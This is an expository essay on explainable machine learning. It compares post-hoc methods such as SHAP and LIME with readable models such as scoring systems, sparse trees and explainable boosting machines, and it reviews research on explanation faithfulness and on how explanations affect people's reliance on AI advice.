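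*XAI-Arena* (2026) lists five methods as widely used: SHAP, LIME, the counterfactual program DiCE, and two global methods. One, *permutation importance*, shuffles the values of one input among the cases and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. The other, the *partial dependence plot*, shows the average output as one input varies. If all eight loan profiles are equally common, long residence raises the average score from 35 to 40, and stable income raises it from 20 to 55. These averages help someone check the model as a whole, but they don't show that long residence adds nothing to the scores of half the applicants.

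The best evidence about companies comes from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of firms were already using AI. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, 81 percent of respondents using AI also used an explainability method, most often Shapley values or feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence on the model. A method's popularity is weak evidence that it describes the model accurately. SHAP, which computes Shapley values, is popular partly because it is exact and fast for the tree-based models that many lenders use.

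## Should high-stakes systems use models that people can read directly?

A lender with a readable model doesn't have to choose between SHAP and LIME, because anyone can follow the model's calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that consequential decisions should use models of this kind. Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. People who rely on the explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Her other main premise is that readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes for data in tables with meaningful columns, so institutions would lose little by switching.

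### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that approximates the original. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten.

But some explanations don't imitate the model. "Without the recent default, the lender would have approved the loan" is exactly true of the loan model with three yes/no inputs, and it makes no claim about other applicants. So the argument shows only that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, not that it must be false. Omissions can still be serious. In Rudin's example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a photo of a husky.

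A model built to imitate another can also match its outputs while relying on different variables. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would then wrongly explain that someone is high-risk because they are Black, although the first model never used race.

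In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran post-hoc explanation methods on a readable model so that they could compare the results with its true ranking of inputs. Only about six of the ten inputs that LIME ranked as most important were in the true top ten, however many samples it used. Kernel SHAP came closer, but needed hundreds of samples.

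Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, got a result more favourable to SHAP. They rebuilt a model's predictions by adding up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input, then measured how closely the rebuilt predictions matched the model's on new cases. On real datasets with related inputs, SHAP did better than LIME and two methods that draw an average curve for each input. But these average results are little help to an applicant trying to judge whether their own explanation is right.

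### Scoring systems, trees and additive models

A *scoring system* is a short list of points to add up. Doctors have written them by hand for decades, and programs can now learn them from data. Rudin shows one that a program called RiskSLIM produced to predict arrest within three years of release from prison. For a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, the reader sees this:

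| Item | Points available | This person |
|---|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher cut-off | +1 | 0 |
| Prior arrests for local ordinance violations | +1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2 (risk: 73.1%)** |

A total of $s$ points corresponds to a risk of $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, which the reader can look up in a printed table. A judge can also see that the list omits the seriousness of the current crime, and can consider it separately. Short lists also reduce clerical mistakes. If a score needs 130 entries and clerks get 1 percent of them wrong, about 73 percent of people will have at least one error in their score.

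RiskSLIM chooses the points $b_1, \dots, b_p$ by solving

$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Big) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of non-zero } b_j),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is input $j$ for person $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if that person was arrested and −1 if not. The first term is small when the scores fit the data, and the second penalizes long lists. Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the problem much harder. Rounding off an ordinary regression would be easier, but tends to give less accurate models.

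A *sparse decision tree* is a short series of yes/no questions. Three questions reproduce all the loan model's decisions. Is the income stable? If not, refuse. Is there a recent default? If so, refuse. Is the residence long? If so, approve; if not, refuse. The explanation for our applicant is the path through the tree, which goes from stable income to recent default to refusal.

Older programs build trees by picking whichever question looks best at each step, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Newer ones search for the tree $f$ that minimizes

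$$(\text{share of training cases misclassified}) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a branch only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. If the eight loan profiles are equally common, refusing everyone is wrong for one profile in eight. The tree fixes that error with three extra end points, which are worth adding if $\lambda$ is below about 0.042.

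One program of this type, CORELS, produces a list of if-then rules. Its list for the Broward County data predicted arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

A *generalized additive model* gives every input its own curve and adds up the results. The general form, which *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) sets out, is

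$$\text{score}(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j(x_j),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $M$ is the number of inputs, and each $s_j$ is a curve that can bend in any way the data require. For a yes/no outcome, a fixed formula then converts the sum into a probability. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds the curves out of many tiny decision trees, each using one input, and then adds terms for a few pairs of inputs. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, the contributions to a single prediction are exact.

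If the eight profiles are equally common, an EBM that had learned the loan formula perfectly would show our applicant's score like this:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average score | 37.5 |
| Stable income | +17.5 |
| Recent default | −10 |
| Long residence | +2.5 |
| Income and residence together | +2.5 |
| **Score** | **50** |

SHAP, with the average profile as its reference, gave +18.75, −10 and +3.75. It splits the joint term equally between income and residence, while the EBM displays it separately. The EBM's display also depends on a choice of reference, since it measures everything from the average applicant and could use another starting point without changing any prediction. But the reader can see the whole formula, including the joint term.

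### Many models fit equally well

Rudin's reason for expecting simple models to compete is that a limited amount of data can't single out one best model. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, as

$$R = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

Here $F$ is the family of models we are considering, $L$ measures error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\epsilon$ is the extra error we will tolerate. If this set is large, and most of the complicated models have a simple model close to them, then the set probably contains a simple model.

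Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, found that when many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, most learning methods perform about equally well and accurate simple models exist. So if logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network all get similar results on a dataset, it is probably worth looking for a readable model. If one complicated method is far more accurate than the rest, there is much less reason to expect that a readable model can match it.

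Credit scoring fits this pattern well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that Hoadley, who worked on credit scores, found that every model with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on his test data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well on the data, and one, an additive model, won a prize.

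When many models are about equally accurate, there may be no single reason for refusing a loan. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows that models with similar accuracy rely on different inputs: boosted trees depended most on an external risk estimate, while logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit applicants were using. A readable model gives the true reason for its own output, but an equally accurate one might have given another reason or approved the loan.

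Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a diabetes prediction model whose blood pressure curve had an odd jump near 60. The program found an equally accurate model whose curve only went down. When a user asked it to flatten the jump completely, it found no such model in the set, which suggests that something in the data was causing the jump.

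### How much accuracy does readability cost?

The broadest recent comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark that ranks methods by how often they beat each other. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings for 99 entries on 51 datasets at the end of October 2026. *Tabular foundation models* held the top places. These are large neural networks that learn from huge numbers of other tables, often artificial ones, and then make predictions for a new table without further training.

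| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Share of comparisons won | Average error gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | no | 1,957 | 95% | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | no | 1,400 | 61% | 17% |
| EBM | yes | 1,254 | 45% | 21% |
| Linear model | yes | 988 | 19% | 34% |

(The last three rows are for weighted combinations of several tuned models. A single tuned EBM scored 1,220.)

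The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than the model's on each dataset, on average. By that measure, the EBM is not far behind boosted trees, which were the standard choice when Rudin wrote. But it is much further behind the newer foundation models. By the usual Elo formula, we should expect the EBM to beat Kumo-Tabular on fewer than one dataset in fifty. So the claim that readable models are generally as accurate as any other has become harder to defend.

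Rankings can make small differences look important, and on some problems the most accurate model is almost no better than a readable one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, logistic regression 0.8405, and the best model, a foundation model called TabICL, 0.8440. Adding two inputs that mostly reflect an existing heart diagnosis raised every model to about 0.89. That improvement is misleading if the aim is to screen people, and the problem is easier to spot in a readable model. The EBM also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. The heart attacks were self-reported, and TabICL is no longer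 among the strongest foundation models.

When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures in New York, accuracy varied by at most 1 percent between algorithms on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find and fix problems in the data, which improved accuracy much more.

Very simple models can be much less accurate than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets by their F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1). Logistic regression scored 0.782 against 0.815 for boosted trees on one dataset, but 0.476 against 0.942 on another. Complex models can also have an advantage on large datasets, which contain enough cases for them to learn fine detail. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that search for a short equation fell behind as the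 number of cases grew. The EBM did best overall, but for yes/no predictions they could not tell in advance which of the other methods would suit a dataset.

The usual readable models hardly apply to images and text. A curve for each pixel would be useless because one pixel means nothing by itself, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a comparable approach to tables, making each prediction a weighted average of known past outcomes. People can read the last step in both designs, but a neural network still computes which cases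 count as similar.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. The weaker rule looks better supported, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model ranges from almost none to a great deal, and nobody can know the loss on a given problem without trying such a model.

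### Readable models can still be unfair or confusing

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' explainable boosting machine (EBM), using a single threshold for everyone, detected 89.0 percent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's. A black box trained on the same data had nearly the same gap. Deleting every term that involved sex from the EBM reduced the average gap from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points, and the rest remained because other inputs act as proxies for sex. Readability helped the researchers see which terms involved sex, but they still needed outcome data for both men and women to find the gap. Amsterdam also found bias in a readable model it had built to detect welfare fraud.

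Curves can be hard to read as well. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) notes that plotting a curve isn't always enough to understand it, and that some additive models produce very complicated curves. When a model has dozens of inputs and uses many pairs of inputs, a reader may be able to check any single term without clearly understanding the whole model.

Rudin argues that a long model can still give short explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a short credit history and a bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or any of hundreds of other combinations. A refused applicant needs to see only one combination that applies to them. That combination fully explains the refusal, but it may not show the applicant how to get approved, because someone who meets two combinations could fix the one they were told about and be refused again.

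### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an EBM on too little data, so that it made errors such as predicting more bicycle rentals in high winds. They showed its curves to 42 people, who practised on 16 cases with feedback and then made their own predictions. The participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with the model's 121. This is encouraging, but every participant saw the curves, so common sense and practice could account for the whole improvement.

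*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. All versions of the model gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

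People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following the model more closely would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment tested whether participants would catch an error. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overvalued it because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see that figure in the formula corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

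Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A lender or hospital could add such a warning to a black box too, since the warning depends on the inputs and not on how the model uses them.

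## Do explanations describe what the model really does?

If an institution keeps a black-box model, people can use an explanation as evidence about the model's decisions only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes. Looking sensible isn't enough, because a model may have relied on something silly, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray, and a faithful explanation would then look silly too. Researchers therefore compare explanations with the model's behaviour, and they have many ways to do so. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

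### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered most, removing them should change the score a lot. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when a program removes the named inputs, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when the program removes everything else:

$$\text{comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } R),$$

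where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case and $R$ is the set of named inputs. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. A third measure, *infidelity*, uses the sizes of the attributions. It is the average squared error when they are used to predict how the score will change.

These measures can contradict each other. Suppose a lender gives everyone 30 points, adds 30 for a stable income, and adds 40 for having both savings and a guarantor. An applicant who has all three gets 100 points. One explanation cites their income and another cites their guarantor. Removing the income lowers the score by 30 points and removing the guarantor lowers it by 40, so the guarantor explanation ranks higher on comprehensiveness. But the applicant would get 60 points with only the income and 30 with only the guarantor, so the income explanation ranks higher on sufficiency.

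*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that this happens because an explanation's claim is often vague. For example, "these inputs mattered" can mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and one can be true without the other.

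The results also depend on which inputs the program removes together. Take the loan model with three yes/no inputs, and the refused applicant who scored 50. Their Shapley values were +35 for income, −20 for the default and +5 for residence, and the model's slopes were +40, −20 and +10. If removing an input means setting it to 0, the two sets of numbers predict these changes:

| Inputs removed | Actual fall in score | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by slopes |
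|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Default | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Residence | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Income and residence | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| All three | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The slopes score perfectly when the program removes one input at a time, but the Shapley values score better when it removes income and residence together. A researcher who reports only one test therefore largely determines which method looks better.

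Removal can also create cases unlike anything in the training data. If a program blacks out part of an X-ray, the score may fall because the image is unusual, even if the hidden part was unimportant. When either of two inputs is enough to produce the result, removing one changes nothing. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this with six models known to follow planted rules. When any one of several triggers was enough, removing one input at a time identified the triggers with a precision of 64 to 66 percent, and LIME's precision fell as low as 49 percent. Kernel SHAP, which removes inputs in combinations, had a precision of 97 to 99 percent.

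### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. The maps barely changed for Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, or for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as the weights were replaced.

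In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions stopped matching the originals almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. So a doctor can't conclude that the network used the lung just because the map follows the lung's edge.

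Passing this test proves little, since a method that produced random noise would pass it too. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers can also build a test in which they know the right explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained models on silhouettes of artificial birds, on the birds' outlines converted into sequences of numbers, and on tables with three inputs. They measured the true importance of each part by changing it and rerunning the model. The training data included birds with missing parts, so that a bird without wings would not be unusual. They then scored nine explanation methods by how closely each matched the true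 importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Best method | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Sequences | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Tables | 0.98 (plain gradient) | 0.56 | 0.60 |

(DeepLIFT is related to Integrated Gradients, and RISE hides random parts of the input.)

No method did well on all three, but the result for tables partly reflects how the test defined importance. It used the change in output when an input fell by one step out of 100, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Kernel SHAP instead compared each input with zero, so some of its apparent error comes from measuring a different quantity.

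*XAI-Units* (2025) points out another problem with planting a rule in the data. The trained model may learn something else, and the test then penalizes explanations that describe the model faithfully. *XAI-Units* therefore uses test models built by hand. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the trained model itself, though they acknowledge that artificial data may not capture the complexity of real cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues avoid both problems by running the methods on a readable model of real heart attack data, but this works only for models simple enough to read.

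### When methods disagree

In practice, people rarely know the right explanation, so they compare methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

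Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs when they used the same large patches of the image.

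Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues also report that there is no established way to resolve such conflicts (*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, 2024).

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as with the loan model. Agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because similar methods can share a flaw.

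### What attributions cannot tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an attribution to predict whether raising an input would raise the score can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score of the reference cases. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input gets the attribution its curve would get alone.

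Suppose two lenders score people on income alone. Both give a score of 40 at zero income and 50 at $50,000. The first lender's score is still rising with income at $50,000, while the second's peaked at $40,000 and is falling. If the reference is zero income, completeness requires the attribution to be 50 − 40 = +10 in both cases. An applicant earning $50,000 who sees "+10" can't tell whether a pay rise would raise their score.

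The theorem says that this can happen for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, under these conditions:

- The input can vary on both sides of the applicant's value, and some reference cases lie outside the range that the question is about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them attributions do reveal how the model behaves.

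Now take any rule for turning attributions into a yes/no answer, such as "positive means that a rise would help". Let its *sensitivity* be the rate at which it is guaranteed to say yes when the answer is yes, and its *specificity* the rate at which it is guaranteed to say no when the answer is no. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

No rule based on these attributions can guarantee better sensitivity and specificity than guessing. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and always answering yes achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

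The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still work for typical models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering an input, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

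Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative result to more methods and showed when it doesn't apply. They call an explanation *informative* if it lets the recipient rule out some behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. SHAP is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could be of any depth. Gradients are uninformative if the model's slope can change arbitrarily fast. Ordinary counterfactuals can also be uninformative, because knowing that one altered application would succeed doesn't tell the recipient whether a slightly different one would. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

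SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows a limit on the depth of the decision tree. Gradients become informative once the recipient knows limits on the model's slope and how fast it changes. A counterfactual becomes informative if the provider can guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the decision, because the recipient then knows that every nearer case gets the same decision as the original. Most programs only search for a close counterfactual and can't give that guarantee.

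These results are about what someone can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what someone could conclude with high probability, so an attribution may still be useful evidence about the models lenders train in practice. But it can't support a firm claim about other cases without more information about the model.

### Near-identical cases and correlated inputs

Fresz and colleagues list *continuity* among the properties people want from explanations: a small change in the case should change the explanation only slightly. A faithful explanation can violate this. Suppose that a score depends on income $x$, in thousands of dollars, as

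$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01 points, but the slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and +11. Two applicants whose incomes differ by about three dollars can have almost the same score but opposite explanations, even though both explanations are computed correctly. Günther and colleagues use functions of this kind to show how gradients become uninformative. Averaging the slope over a few hundred dollars gives about +1. This average is much more useful to someone considering a better-paid job, but it doesn't describe the slope at their exact income.

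Correlated inputs cause a different kind of instability, which appears when developers retrain the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be *faithful* to each model, *stable* under retraining and *complete*, meaning free of ties. If two inputs carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to place one input above the other, and a faithful one has to place the first on top for one model and the second on top for the other, so the ranking can't stay the same after retraining.

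Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is retrained 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, income could rank as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable attributions in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. For boosted trees, they calculate that under idealised assumptions the input picked first is given $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as the input it is correlated with, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, that is nearly three times as much.

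*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found more violations of its faithfulness check when inputs were correlated. Across sets of almost equally accurate models, the violation rate was 6 percent on Californian house prices and 20 to 26 percent on wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which reduced reversals to below 1 percent. But if a lender used only one of those models to refuse an applicant, the average attribution describes how such models usually behave and may misdescribe the one that made the decision. The lender could avoid this by deciding with the average score of all the models, since the Shapley values of an average score are the average of the models' Shapley values.

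### Explanations supplied by the system's owner

The problems described so far arise even when everyone is honest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that people can also engineer explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. It concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair.

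A lender, employer or software vendor has an interest in any dispute about its own system, so its explanation, which may well be true, needs support from evidence it does not control. An auditor would want to run the model on cases they choose and see decisions and outcomes for each group. A rejected applicant can usually do neither, so they have little means of checking the explanation.

### How to use explanations that may be unfaithful

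Researchers who still see a use for these methods recommend deciding what question an explanation should answer before choosing a method. For a loan refusal, the question might be what separated this applicant from people who were approved. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, developed to answer this question. The procedure combines related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into one factor, uses an approved profile as the reference, and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. According to the paper, the purpose of a refusal notice can justify some of these choices but leaves others open.

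Combining inputs can remove some disagreements. In the loan model, the Shapley values and the slopes differed only because income and residence share a joint term. If we treat the two as one factor, "stability", its attribution is +40 and the default's is −20. Those numbers correctly predict the effect of removing either factor or both. But the applicant no longer learns how much was due to income and how much to residence. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a more general argument for explaining groups of inputs. It proves that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs.

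Institutions can also report how uncertain an explanation is. Fresz and colleagues want explanations to come with estimates of how likely they are to be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends testing a method with several faithfulness measures and publishing where the results differ, because a method that ranks first on one measure can rank last on another. For the credit model, an institution might report that income and the debt ratio were both important but that it can't tell from the data which mattered more.

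The most defensible use of an uncertain explanation is to suggest a hypothesis that someone then tests on the model directly. If an attribution suggests that a lender's model uses postcodes, an auditor with access can change the postcode in many applications and count how many decisions change. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs such a test needs. To find out whether a model responds to one input, try $n$ random values within a range $\delta$ of the original. If the model's output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the smallest effect worth finding is $\varepsilon$, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

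$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction is the worst-case chance that a single run exposes the effect. With $L = 1$, an effect of 1 percent and a range of 5 percent, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs are enough to detect the effect more than 90 percent of the time. Ten inputs that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a fast model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

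Direct tests are better at exposing false alarms than at finding what an explanation missed. If SHAP gives postcode an attribution near zero, the auditor may never think to test it. Auditors therefore also need a list of inputs to test regardless of what the explanations show, starting with protected attributes and likely proxies.

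## Do explanations help people notice an AI system's mistakes?

An auditor who doubts an explanation can run more tests on the model. A doctor or loan officer usually has only the case, the AI's advice and perhaps an explanation, and must decide whether to follow the advice. In experiments, explanations make these decisions slightly more accurate on average, mainly because people follow the AI more often. There is much less evidence that explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong, and some explanations make wrong advice more convincing.

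### Measuring reliance

Suppose an AI system predicts whether borrowers will repay, and a loan officer can follow or override each prediction. We can measure *overreliance* as the share of wrong advice that people follow, and *underreliance* as the share of right advice that they override. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both are low. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the rates of overreliance and underreliance are $o$ and $u$, then for yes/no decisions

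$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o).$$

The first term counts the right advice that people follow, and the second counts the wrong advice that they override.

Suppose an AI gives a loan officer correct advice on 80 of 100 borrowers. Without explanations, the officer follows 70 percent of both the correct and the incorrect advice. The table compares this with two ways explanations might change the officer's behaviour.

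| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Explanations make the officer follow all advice more often | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanations help the officer tell right advice from wrong | 72 | 14 | 86 |

If the officer follows 90 percent of all advice, whether or not it is correct, accuracy rises by 12 points, but the officer catches only two errors instead of six. The rise in accuracy could be mistaken for a success for explanations, yet the officer would be even more accurate by never overriding the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that following more advice also limits how much a person can improve on the AI's accuracy. Someone who follows 90 of these 100 predictions will make between 70 and 90 correct decisions,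 however skilled they are.

Agreeing with the AI also doesn't show that it influenced the officer, who might have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. It excludes cases where the first answer already matched the AI's. This measures influence better, but people who commit to an answer first may be less willing to change it, and many real systems show the advice straight away.

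Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for either measure, because someone can trust a system and still check its advice, or distrust it and follow it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies that met its criteria for measuring appropriate reliance from behaviour, which excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched.

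### More following, same number of errors caught

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, had assessed each car in advance, and the researchers picked the cars so that its verdict was correct for 75 percent of them. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short written explanation.

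With explanations, participants followed 74.6 percent of the right advice, compared with 69.9 percent without them. They overrode 37.7 percent of the wrong advice, down from 40.0 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points. These results are much closer to the second row of the table than to the third. When participants overrode the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one about twice as often as they corrected an error, so following its advice more often was bound to raise accuracy.

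Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed separately what the AI had concluded from the photos and from the car's specifications. They expected people to take a disagreement between the two as a sign that the overall verdict might be wrong. Instead, people ignored disagreements and treated agreement as proof that the verdict was right, although the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two agreed. Participants who saw this display overrode 35.8 percent of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 41.9 percent for those who didn't.

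### The average benefit is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that were either correct or incorrect. Haag included only studies that gave each kind of help to a different group, because practice could affect the results if the same people tried several kinds. Haag also excluded studies that asked people to guess the model's output.

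| Comparison | Standardised effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI advice alone (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
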